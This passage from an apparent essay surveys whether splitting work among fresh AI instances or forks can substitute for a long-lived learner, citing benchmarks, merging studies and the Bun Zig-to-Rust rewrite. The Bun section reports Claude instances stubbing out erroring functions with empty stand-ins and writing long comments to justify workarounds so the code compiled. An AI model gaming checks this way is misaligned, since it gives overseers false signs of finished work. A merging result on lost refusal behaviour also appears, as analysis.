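4. A person would learn as she read. After some weeks the sentences would start to make sense, and so would her own notes. If she could send those notes back to herself before she had studied the subject, her past self would still need weeks to learn it.

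He predicted that if someone trained a model on data without any trace of linear algebra and then put several textbooks on the subject in its context, the model would be unable to answer tricky questions that went beyond the books or to build on their ideas. He thought it would fail just as badly with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices in the 1800s, so a record of how someone learned the subject would not help.

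Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run that experiment when he wrote. His evidence was indirect, such as the billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on training data. That spending fits his view that models use concepts well only if those concepts appeared in their training data.

Byrnes distinguishes information, such as what is going on in a project, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about it. He says that no system of notes would let a fifteen-year-old do the work of the expert she could become after twenty years in a field. He was comparing language models with people, but his argument carries over easily to amplification, with workers in place of tokens. Every worker in a tree of model instances has the same weights, so if one can't understand a note, the next one can't either. His earlier example of the colleague who leaves the meeting was about a missing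 fact, whereas here the workers can have all the notes and still not understand them.

### What the replies get right

One commenter in the discussion agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but disputed that this was inevitable. He first addressed the models' limited number of layers. Every token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so the result of the last layer can influence the first layer one token later. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 sequential steps. If it writes a good explanation of a matrix, its early layers can use that explanation as a starting point.

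Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. He didn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

This is probably more than the text needs to do, because the model has to produce only one useful token per pass, and an explanation written for a particular question can leave out a lot. Suppose a worker has to predict how people in a city will travel in the long run if, every year, 10% of drivers switch to the bus and 20% of bus passengers switch to driving. A note could tell the worker to look for numbers that the yearly switching leaves unchanged. With 2,000 drivers and 1,000 passengers, 200 people move in each direction, so twice as many people will drive as take the bus. The worker has found an eigenvector using only arithmetic. But the note can't help the worker recognise the same idea in a question about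 how a bridge vibrates. For that, somebody has to know the concept well enough to see it without being told, as Ramanujan could with Pell's equation and as Naur thought programmers could with their own programs.

The commenter next argued that a model's activations can do the same job as changed weights. Activations are intermediate results that the model keeps for all the text in its context and uses as it writes. After the model has written an explanation of matrices, the activations stored at the final full stop might contain a usable concept of a matrix, which the model could use in later tokens without working it out again.

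Another participant objected that the early layers of a new pass can use only what early layers stored in previous passes, after little processing. The richer results become available only in the later layers, when the pass is nearly over. The only route from the last layer back to the first is the written token, which carries about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. The commenter agreed with this description and said only that models might be able to manage despite it.

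He also thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for a different explanation when it notices that it hasn't understood. He admitted that this would be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that the leading companies already train models to get better at something similar. When a model reaches the end of its context window and writes a summary so that it can carry on, it is passing compressed information to a future instance.

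Some researchers have tried to train a model with fixed weights to imitate another program's whole learning process, using recordings of that program improving at a game. If this worked, it would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. He replied that these studies don't separate learning the game from learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss, and then beats it in two, has only learned how to beat the boss. He proposed ending the recordings before the original program has finished improving and seeing whether the model continues to get better. A commenter who had cited one study as passing such a test rechecked it and agreed that he had misread the graph.

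The reply that limits the argument most concerns AI research, where much of the work may need few new concepts. Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, gave Byrnes a small example in early 2026. He said that a coding model, a newcomer with no memory of his project, needed about thirty seconds to understand a file he had written a year earlier, less time than he needed to get back into it himself. Byrnes answered that there is so much code on the internet that almost any program resembles something in the training data. He also said that these models had become more powerful than he would have guessed earlier, though he still expected them to struggle with subjects that no person had written about.

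This makes his position harder to test than it first appears, because whenever a model handles unfamiliar material, someone could say that the concepts weren't really new. The linear algebra experiment would avoid this problem because the researchers would know exactly what they had left out.

### Measuring whether a model improves

A model's score on a task doesn't show whether it learned anything while doing it. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about a test called Continual Learning Bench, describes a way to separate the two. The testers run each system through a sequence of related tasks twice. The first time, it keeps its notes, its growing context or whatever else it uses as memory. The second time, they wipe the memory after every task. The benchmark calls the difference between the two scores the gain:

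gain = score with memory − score without memory

A hypothetical system that scores 80 with memory and 78 without it has a gain of 2. Another that scores 60 with memory and 40 without it has a gain of 20, so it learned much more, even though it scored lower.

In one task, a model answers questions by searching an unfamiliar database. At first it needs many searches to find out how the tables fit together, but a system that learns should need fewer over time. Partway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Other tasks include forecasting sales and playing poker against opponents with weaknesses to exploit.

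In the first results, the simplest approach, leaving all the earlier experience in the model's context, performed best. It beat more elaborate systems for managing the context, both on total score and when Asawa took cost into account. He cautioned that the tasks were of medium length and might not have tested this approach hard enough.

In the sales task, a model learned that its forecast was too high, lowered it, learned that it was now too low, and went back to its original mistake. In an epidemiology task, a system with a notepad came across the definitions it needed but dismissed them as belonging to a different study. This second failure can happen even without layers of new concepts, if the reader isn't sure what the notes are for.

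None of this quite tests Byrnes's claim, because a model that learns which table holds the customers' addresses has gained information in his sense, but it already knew what a table was. The benchmark does show that models with fixed weights can improve through experience when the new material is information of this kind, as is much of what a transport planner learns about her city.

### Turning a document into changed weights

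If the trouble is that weights stay fixed, a natural remedy is to change them. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a fast way of doing this. They build on a method called context distillation, in which one copy of a model sees a document and another doesn't. Training adjusts the second copy until it answers questions as the first one does. In symbols, it makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions x:

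KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

Here c is the document, y is an answer, θ is the original weights, and θc is the adjusted weights. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

Doing this separately for every document is slow. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network, with 309 million parameters, to predict the result. This network processes a document once and produces a small set of changes to the model's weights in under a second. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its context.

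One test was to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The model normally handles about 8,000 tokens. With the weight changes, it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although the second network had trained on texts no longer than 256 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, compared with more than 12 gigabytes for the ordinary method. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, the model's score was 82.5% of what it scored with the passage in its prompt.

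A worker could therefore take in a document almost instantly and keep it. But this doesn't yet answer Byrnes, because the training target in the formula is whatever the original model would say with the document in view. If that model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, the adjusted copy will learn the same confusion. The method also cuts long documents into chunks and processes each one separately with the original weights, but to learn a subject that builds on itself, a model would need to absorb chapter one before it read chapter two. When a commenter brought up this work, Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they weren't what he meant by real continual learning.

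Others are less sure that anything fundamental is missing. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent decades on the tendency of networks to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, a problem that is much smaller in large models that have already trained on a great deal of text. Models remain weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier, as it does for a mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts. Writing notes, looking them up and then distilling them into the weights might together be enough, but the essay leaves open whether researchers will instead have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's context and its weights. It adds that a model might not need to learn a field as efficiently as a mathematician does to have new insights in it, and that models recently seem to have had some.

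*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the hopeful case that long contexts and good retrieval might serve every practical purpose even if they work nothing like human learning, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But the essay also gives reasons for doubt, including the difficulty of retrieving the right information.

### Workers who stop before they have learned

Byrnes's four-step argument is about workers who can't change enough before they stop, whether or not they are arranged in a tree. If he is right, a single model with fixed weights and a notebook will get stuck in the same place as a tree of workers, however long it works, but people who answer one another's questions for years and remember what they learn won't.

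Notes that take learning to use are still a serious problem for trees of short-lived workers. Suppose a subject takes 200 hours to learn. If 800 people each spend fifteen minutes on it, they put in 200 hours in total, but all of them are still beginners. Ought's calculation that a tree can contain more than a career's worth of thought is correct, but those hours don't add up to a career's worth of learning. Giving each worker a month would help, but it would sacrifice the short, easily recorded pieces of work that made amplification attractive.

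Workers who are copies of the transport planner from three years ago already have the layers of concepts on which her newer knowledge rests. They could probably read her notes on the new line in a few days and understand nearly all of them, but a newcomer to transport planning could not. The notes become harder for the copies as the planner forms more new ideas after the copying, though these may be few even if she has learned thousands of facts.

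Distillation also changes the weights after every turn of the loop, so later copies can start with algebra that earlier copies had to work out. Byrnes accepts that a model trained repeatedly on its own output would be a real continual learner by his definition, but he doesn't think a closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. When a commenter mentioned a recent system that had done well in mathematics, Byrnes replied that it relied on proof-checking software to tell good proofs from bad ones, and said that time would tell.

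The loop can work through a subject in this way only if workers who know just the layers below each new layer can understand it in the few minutes they each have. Textbook writers arrange mature subjects so that each part builds on the ones before it, though they allow the reader weeks. When one person has built up a subject alone, nobody has yet worked out the order in which to teach it.

Distillation never changes H, the person who splits the questions and combines the answers, so H begins every session with the same education as before. By the time X understands Hessian-free optimization, H may still not know calculus. H can then take a few months to study it, or combine the answers without understanding them.

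## How language-model systems fare when tasks are split among fresh contexts

Language models avoid several problems that Ought had with volunteers. Thousands of instances can work at once, they aren't limited to an hour of work, and all of them can program. Each instance sees only what is in its context window, the text it can read at one time, so a system that sends subquestions to new instances is a form of factored cognition, even if its designers don't call it that.

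EleutherAI, a research group, made an early attempt at splitting tasks with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In one experiment, GPT-3 evaluated expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. It got 66% of the simplest ones right when it wrote out every step, and 15% when it had to answer at once. But it wrote all the steps in one context, so the result shows only that writing out steps helps. A second experiment used separate queries. Some listed the values that GPT-3 would need to evaluate a function, and others found those values and combined them. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% on the simplest functions. With three layers of functions, accuracy was only 0.9%, since one wrong value could make the whole answer wrong.

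### One move of a puzzle per worker

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found a way to stop such errors from building up. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution by themselves could usually manage five or six disks, and almost never more.

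The system handles each move as follows:

1. A fresh worker receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The worker returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, for instance because a disk is missing from the position.
4. More workers answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
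5. The winning position goes to the worker who makes the next move.

If workers err once in a thousand moves, which is roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies, a solution without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes. Let p be the chance that a worker is right, k the lead that an answer needs, and s the number of moves. Even if all the mistaken workers agree with one another, the chance of a perfect solution is

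(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote has a 0.999 probability of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model.

Voting works this well only on small pieces of a task. A worker with the same error rate who had to make 10,000 moves in one go would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so a vote would hardly ever include two matching correct replies.

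The task also suits fresh workers because they have so little to pass on. A position is a list of which peg each disk is on, since the rules settle the order on every peg. That takes about 32 bits, and the strategy needs one more to show whether the last move involved the smallest disk. The bound on one-way notes doesn't matter here because the whole string is only 33 bits long. The worker who makes move 900,000 is at no disadvantage for having missed the earlier moves, because nobody learned anything from them that would help later.

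The workers also didn't have to think of a plan, because every prompt told them to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues separate "insights", such as finding this strategy, from "execution", and say that they tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, their workers also proposed and voted on ways to split the problem. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Methods for long multiplication are well known, though, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't feasibly be split into such small steps.

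Voting also depends on workers making different mistakes. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, though discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting because some workers read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and thought disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2. The correct answer won because more workers gave it. If most workers share a mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win. For example, if the transport planner were copied a thousand times before she learned that the depot floor was weak, every copy would vote for electric buses.

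### Searching a text that no worker reads whole

A system can also split a task whose material is far too long to pass between contexts. Earlier methods for long texts, such as the recursive book summaries that OpenAI researchers worked on in 2021, mostly suited one kind of task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) wanted a method that would work for any task.

The system stores the text in a programming environment. The main model, GPT-5 in most of the tests, receives only a brief description of the text, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to search the text or cut it up, and the code can send any piece, with a question, to a fresh instance of the smaller GPT-5-mini. In deeper versions, these instances can also write code and call further instances. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as opening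 a local context for a subproblem and returning only the answer, which means that anything else the instance found is lost.

These are the scores, out of 100, with GPT-5 as the main model:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no fresh instances | One level of instances | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
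| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

For BrowseComp-Plus, the second column of scores is a better baseline than GPT-5's zero, since it shows what code could do without splitting the task among workers. The zero isn't useful because the task's thousand documents came to at least six million tokens and GPT-5 can take in only 272,000. Each question depends on a handful of documents, so once code could search for them, fresh instances added little.

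Fresh instances added much more on OOLONG, where nearly every line matters. In these tasks, the model gets a long list of questions and has to work out, for instance, which types are most common. Keywords don't reliably show what a question is about, but a fresh instance can label one line without seeing the others, and ordinary code can count the labels. This method solved 56% of the 50 tasks, compared with 44% when GPT-5 read the whole list itself.

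The OOLONG-Pairs task is to find every pair of entries that meets some condition. Combining facts was hardest for the planner's workers because nobody had told them which facts to combine. It was manageable here because the condition was given in advance.

Splitting tasks could also lower scores. With a different main model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on CodeQA fell from 66 without fresh instances to 56 with one level of them and 44 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, which spread when every instance also writes code. Their explanation is simpler than treating the drop as support for Naur's doubts about learning a program from its documents. CodeQA does ask about the workings of large programs, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher on it with one or two levels than with none.

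Their results on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts, are more informative about splitting. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone and 50.6% when it could call fresh instances, but the effect varied widely by subject. Chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added advice on how to divide the problems, mathematics recovered to 32.0% and computer science to 46.0%, and the overall figure reached 65.6%. They don't report how GPT-5.2 would have done alone with similar advice, so some of the gain might not have required splitting. Still, without advice, GPT-5.2 did much worse on mathematics when left to divide the problems itself, as HCH's workers must, than when it worked alone.

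Models can be trained to get better at splitting tasks among fresh contexts. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored a median of 28% higher after Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 recordings of a larger model splitting up unrelated tasks. This fits Shah's point that designers can train one model in a way of working and then copy that model.

### When a team does worse than one model

A team of agents, which are models that repeatedly take an action and receive the result, usually uses more computing than a single agent. The extra computing could help even if splitting the task doesn't. To separate the two effects, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked independently and combined their results at the end. In others, they worked under a coordinator,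 exchanged messages with each other, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, arrangements and tasks.

A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts of a question separately. That improvement would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. On web browsing, letting agents talk to one another improved results by 9.2%. On planning tasks from a game, where each step limits the later ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.

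The Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential as any planning game, so the need to work in order can't fully explain the difference in results. Each worker on the puzzle received everything that mattered about the earlier moves. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps one continuous memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it.

Another explanation they give is that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with less room to think. Meyerson and colleagues had no such limit and used at least three workers on every move. A fixed budget is a sensible test for a company choosing between one agent and five, but it is too strict for HCH, which has unlimited labour. The planning results also don't separate the harm from coordinating from the harm from losing shared memory.

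By Kim and colleagues' measure, mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently, but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. They also found that using a team tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task. Splitting any particular task therefore becomes less useful as models improve, although people will also give better models harder tasks.

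The researchers' formula for predicting scores explained only about 37% of the variation, but it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out test cases.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the total number of tokens used by teams of agents building web applications kept rising as the teams grew, while tokens per agent were lowest at about eight members. These figures measure efficiency and don't show whether a larger team would have built a better application.

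On the whole, these numbers support the view that splitting helps when the information workers pass on is small, contains everything the next worker needs, and is easy to check. The evidence is indirect, because each study used different tasks and models, and none changed one of these properties while holding the others fixed.

### Where the teams break down

Cemri and colleagues studied the records of teams that failed in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which is another way to learn what gets lost between workers. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports, apparently from a smaller set of about 200 records, that about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the task or the system, 37% from agents being at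 odds with one another, and 21% from poor checking.

Cemri and colleagues didn't expect better models to solve all of this, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about companies. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that problems remained when an early version of the Cemri study tried clearer roles and better coordination.

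Agents rarely seemed to withhold useful information. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories, puts withheld information at 0.8%, compared with 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification and 15.7% for repeating earlier steps. The low rate may not count against the premise that important knowledge can't pass through messages, because annotators can recognise withheld information only if they know that it mattered. If nobody connects the depot floor with electric buses, the agents will appear to cooperate well even though their plan is bad.

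Most of the systems in that study let agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context, which is closer to factored cognition. Some familiar failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur there, but others do, including "undiscovered capability", which sounds much like the problem with the depot floor.

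These catalogues are more informative about the kinds of failure than about how much harm each does. For example, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses occur in discussions that reach the right one.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner split up a much larger job, on software that many people use. He had created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the programming language Zig, and he wanted to move it to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting 535,496 lines in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows. Up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, and the job cost around $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the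 code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its models before release, so he isn't a neutral witness. The new version is in use, however. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release, which fits Sumner's account.

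Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. A workflow then traced how Bun used every field in its data structures and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory had to last. Before starting on all 1,448 files, Sumner tried the process on three of them. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes and a fourth made corrections.

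The table is some evidence that workers can divide up entangled knowledge. The point at which a program can safely free a piece of memory may depend on code in several files, and Bun's programmers had kept track of some of these dependencies only by paying very close attention. The workflow turned them into entries that a newcomer could look up, which was possible because the code contained everything that determined when the memory could be freed.

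The old code also made most shared understanding unnecessary, because it already specified what each new file should do. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the same structure, so Bun's workers, unlike Naur's second team, never had to decide what the program should become and didn't need to build a theory of it in Naur's sense. The human team kept its own theory, since Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig version can understand the Rust one.

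The compiler and the tests checked the instances' work. After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by part of the program and divided among the instances. Relay's players had nothing like this to point them to their faulty line. Bun's tests made over a million individual checks on some platforms. They were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so they worked on both. Sumner adopted the new code only after it had passed the tests on all six platforms.

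Even so, the workers could satisfy a check without doing the job. When the goal was to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and adjusting the workflows like this. He had been working on Bun since 2021, so an expert with years of experience on the project was supervising the short-lived workers.

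By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all of which now have fixes. Most came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently. One of the others came from a failure to hand over work. The Zig code had set the block size in a list of file names to 2,048. An instance wrote 64 instead, with a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the proper value. No later phase did, and the program crashed on some large projects. The comment was clear, but it could only help if a later worker treated it as a task.

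### What every worker already knew

One of Bun's reviewers, which saw only the changed lines, noticed that the new code would free some memory while libuv, a widely used library, was still using it. The reviewer didn't need an explanation of libuv because Claude had learned how it behaves in training. All the workers in these systems share a vast amount of such background knowledge, so the results don't directly test whether tacit knowledge that one agent acquired after training can pass to the others.

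EleutherAI's third experiment suggests that dividing a task doesn't make up for knowledge that the workers lack. GPT-3 had to answer mathematical word problems with five possible answers each. Even with worked examples and an intermediate step, it got only 22.5% right, compared with 20% for guessing. The problems often required a relation such as distance equals speed times time, which the examples didn't always state. The data were also full of errors, so missing knowledge may not be the only reason for the low score.

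Agents that start out identical soon learn different things. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. These differences are a small-scale example of later-acquired knowledge, and they built up within a single task.

A direct test would let one agent work on a project for months and then compare it with fresh copies that had only its notes. Researchers could start much smaller, with a version of the Towers of Hanoi in which hidden rules made certain disks stick to certain pegs, and players could discover this only by trying. The position would no longer contain everything the next worker needed, so workers would have to write down what they had learned. A note could easily describe a sticking disk, but researchers could then make the hidden rules harder to put into words and see when the fresh workers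 fell behind a single player who remembered the whole game.

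## Copying the whole learner instead of starting fresh

An agent that has worked on a project for months is still software, so its owner could copy it along with everything it has learned. Workers made this way would already know the project and wouldn't need notes about it.

Such a copy is a fork. A learner's state consists of its weights and whatever it stores outside them, such as a record of recent events. A fork made at time t starts with the original's exact state at t, and from then on each changes only through its own experience. A fork of the transport planner made this morning remembers all her work on the new line, which a copy from three years ago would lack.

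Some programming tools already offer a limited version of this copying. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a fork inherits the main agent's whole conversation, whereas an ordinary sub-agent starts without it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar arrangement. The weights of these models don't change while they work, so a fork mainly gains the conversation. A fork of a persistent learner would also inherit weights that years of experience had changed.

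### What copying solves, and for how long

At the moment of copying, all three obstacles behind the second premise disappear. The planner can't explain her feel for the council, but a fork can use it at once because it runs the same network. Nobody has to work out in advance which facts a worker will need, since every fork remembers the weak depot floor, the heavier buses and the overnight charging, and thinking of one can remind it of the others. A fork also doesn't need months to understand the report on the clay, because it already has the concepts the planner learned by studying. But its instructions still have to mention that the new buses are electric, or nothing will remind it of the floor.

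The obstacles come back as the forks learn different things. Suppose the planner makes a hundred forks and each works for a year. Together they gain a hundred years of experience, but each has only one. The fork that negotiated with contractors has learned to sense when they are bluffing, and the fork that worked on drainage has formed new concepts that the others would need weeks to learn. In Relay, knowledge that was a few hours old was already hard to pass on. Forks of one expert would have far more in common than Relay's volunteers did, so they could probably work apart for much longer before sharing knowledge became a serious problem.

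### Hanson's workers for a day

An obvious precaution is to end each fork before it has learned much. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy that works this way. Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, and a copy of an em starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits as the original. "Spurs" do most of the work. An em makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by the end of the day. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the spur's own time.

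If the planner were an em, she could make twenty spurs at nine o'clock and give each a different proposal to review. The spur reviewing the electric bus proposal would remember the depot floor and reject the plan. At ten she would have twenty verdicts, each from someone who knew the city as well as she did. These spurs are much closer to what amplification needs than a tree of newcomers is.

But she would remember none of the reviewing. A spur might notice that a certain contractor always underestimates drainage, but she would learn this only if the spur thought to mention it. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from their tasks. He also expects ems to train one copy for a job and then copy it many times, which makes training cheaper. Someone still has to spend a long time learning, so the tree of short-lived workers depends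 on a long-lived agent.

### Whether workers do better with the whole history

Language models allow a rough test of whether inheriting everything helps. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent creates workers as it needs them. The paper compares three ways of briefing those workers, using 50 questions from GAIA, a test of practical research tasks. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly when workers received only their instructions, 84% (one question fewer) when they inherited the main agent's full context, and 96% when the main agent selected what to pass on.

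*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examines one way a full history can do harm. In one of its tasks, a worker sees a list of purchases and must say which category cost the most. Groceries total $70 and dining totals $115. Some workers also inherit the delegating agent's notes, including an old note that groceries are ahead, which was true before the last dining bills arrived. Every worker has the figures needed to answer correctly.

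They tested four versions of the model Qwen3. Workers given the up-to-date note and 32 copies of the outdated one averaged 73.7%, compared with 71.5% with no notes and 94.8% with only the up-to-date note. The effect of the full set of notes varied widely by model. The version with 1.7 billion parameters did 19 points worse than with no notes, while the two largest did 13 and 15 points better. When the set included only one copy of the outdated note, all four did better than with no notes.

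A history with thirty-two copies of the same mistake is artificial, and the researchers made the selection themselves, knowing which note was right. Their most worrying result for forks came when they removed the correct note and left only the outdated copies. Even the two largest versions then followed the mistake at least 90% of the time, although the figures they were given showed it was wrong. A fork inherits the learner's errors along with its knowledge, and may have trouble noticing an error the learner never corrected.

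These results seem to favour a good message over a full copy. But the main agent in AOrchestra knew each worker's task when it chose what to send, which is much easier than writing one note to cover any question that might come up. None of the tasks needed years of experience. The tests show that long or outdated histories can distract current models, but a learner that keeps its experience in its weights wouldn't have to reread it for every task.

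*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, reports a harder test. GPT-5.4 had to write 423 programs with proofs that a computer could check, using up to 50 calls to the model for each. In one design, a main agent could either let an earlier worker continue with its full record or send a new worker with only advice. This design solved 81.8% of the problems. Letting new workers also start from an earlier worker's record raised the figure to 88.2%. A single agent working without interruption solved 95.0%.

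Yao also changed the instructions to encourage the main agent to build on earlier records, so inheritance may not explain the whole gain. Inheritance seems to have mostly saved effort. In the second round of work, new workers solved about 18% of their problems whether or not they inherited a record. But those who inherited one searched the mathematical library 7 times on average instead of 15, because they could see what earlier workers had found. Existing workers who continued did better, but the main agent was probably choosing the ones that were close to a proof.

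On the hardest group of problems, the branching design led at small budgets but finished at 72.6%, against 87.1% for the single agent. Yao attributes the shortfall to the main agent's decisions, each of which could interrupt work that needed more time. Dividing the work can therefore hurt results even when the workers inherit everything.

### Putting separate experience back together

A fork receives the learner's knowledge without anyone having to put it into words, but it still has to return what it learned. One way is to write a report. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) describes a version of this for language models, called *context folding*. Each worker starts with everything the main agent has read so far, and when the worker finishes, the system compresses its work into a summary. But a summary is a message between workers, so all three obstacles apply to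 it.

The alternative is to combine the weights directly, which researchers call model merging. In the simplest method, they take the changes that each fork has made to the original weights and average them:

θ_merged = θ_0 + (1/N) × [(θ_1 − θ_0) + … + (θ_N − θ_0)]

Here θ_0 is the original set of weights, N is the number of forks, and θ_1 to θ_N are the forks' weights after they have worked separately. Suppose one weight starts at 5. If one fork raises it to 7 and another lowers it to 3, the average is 5 and the two changes cancel out. If one fork out of ten raises it to 7 and the others leave it at 5, the average is 5.2, and an increase of 0.2 may be too small to preserve what that fork learned.

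Averaging works best when the forks' weights have barely changed, and *Model Merging* (2026) explains why. A single training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's errors on its data. If every fork takes one equal step from the same starting point, the average of their changes is the step that one learner would have taken with all their data. But each fork's second step depends on where its first one led, so as the forks keep training, their average stops matching what a single learner would have done. Models trained until they stopped improving merged no better than models that had gone through their data once.

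Two models can each be good while a model halfway between them is bad. To measure this, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and record how far the error rises above the average of the two ends, which they call the barrier. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained copies of small Qwen models separately on mathematics, programming, following instructions, multilingual text and safety, merged them at different stages, and found that the barrier grew steadily with training. When each copy had received five times its best amount of training, simple averaging lost 14 to 23 percentage points on average, and as many as 45 in mathematics.

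A more selective method, TIES, did better. It discards small changes, picks one direction for each weight where the copies disagree, and averages only the changes in that direction. Its results improved by 2.5 to 8.7 points as the copies trained past their individual best. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) had earlier found that longer training lowered accuracy for every merging method it tested, including TIES. Kozodoi and colleagues think the difference may come from their larger models and the way they trained them. They found that the barrier was still moderate after the longest training, but their training method allowed only a restricted kind of change to the weights.

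The 2025 study traced the loss to difficult examples that the separate models had memorised but the merged model didn't retain. Merging the planner's forks could cause a similar loss, since much of her expertise is her memory of exceptions like the depot floor. A method that discards small changes might also lose such a fact if only one fork had learned it. The studies used a few subjects with thousands of training examples each, so they don't show how well forks would merge after a year of varied work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that nobody has yet established exactly when simple averaging is sure to work.

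Frequent merging might avoid the worst of this. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging saved versions of one model from the same training run often improves it. Those versions come from successive points in one run, though, while forks learn separately, and forks that merged every hour would have to keep pausing. They would become something close to a single learner working in many places at once. That learner could be very capable, but its owner would no longer have separate workers that start, finish a small job and stop.

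Merging can also weaken safety training. When Kozodoi and colleagues averaged their largest models, the result refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, compared with 68.5% when they merged the models with TIES. If one fork had learned to be careful about something, the merged learner could lose that caution without anyone deciding to remove it.

### The learner's motives come too

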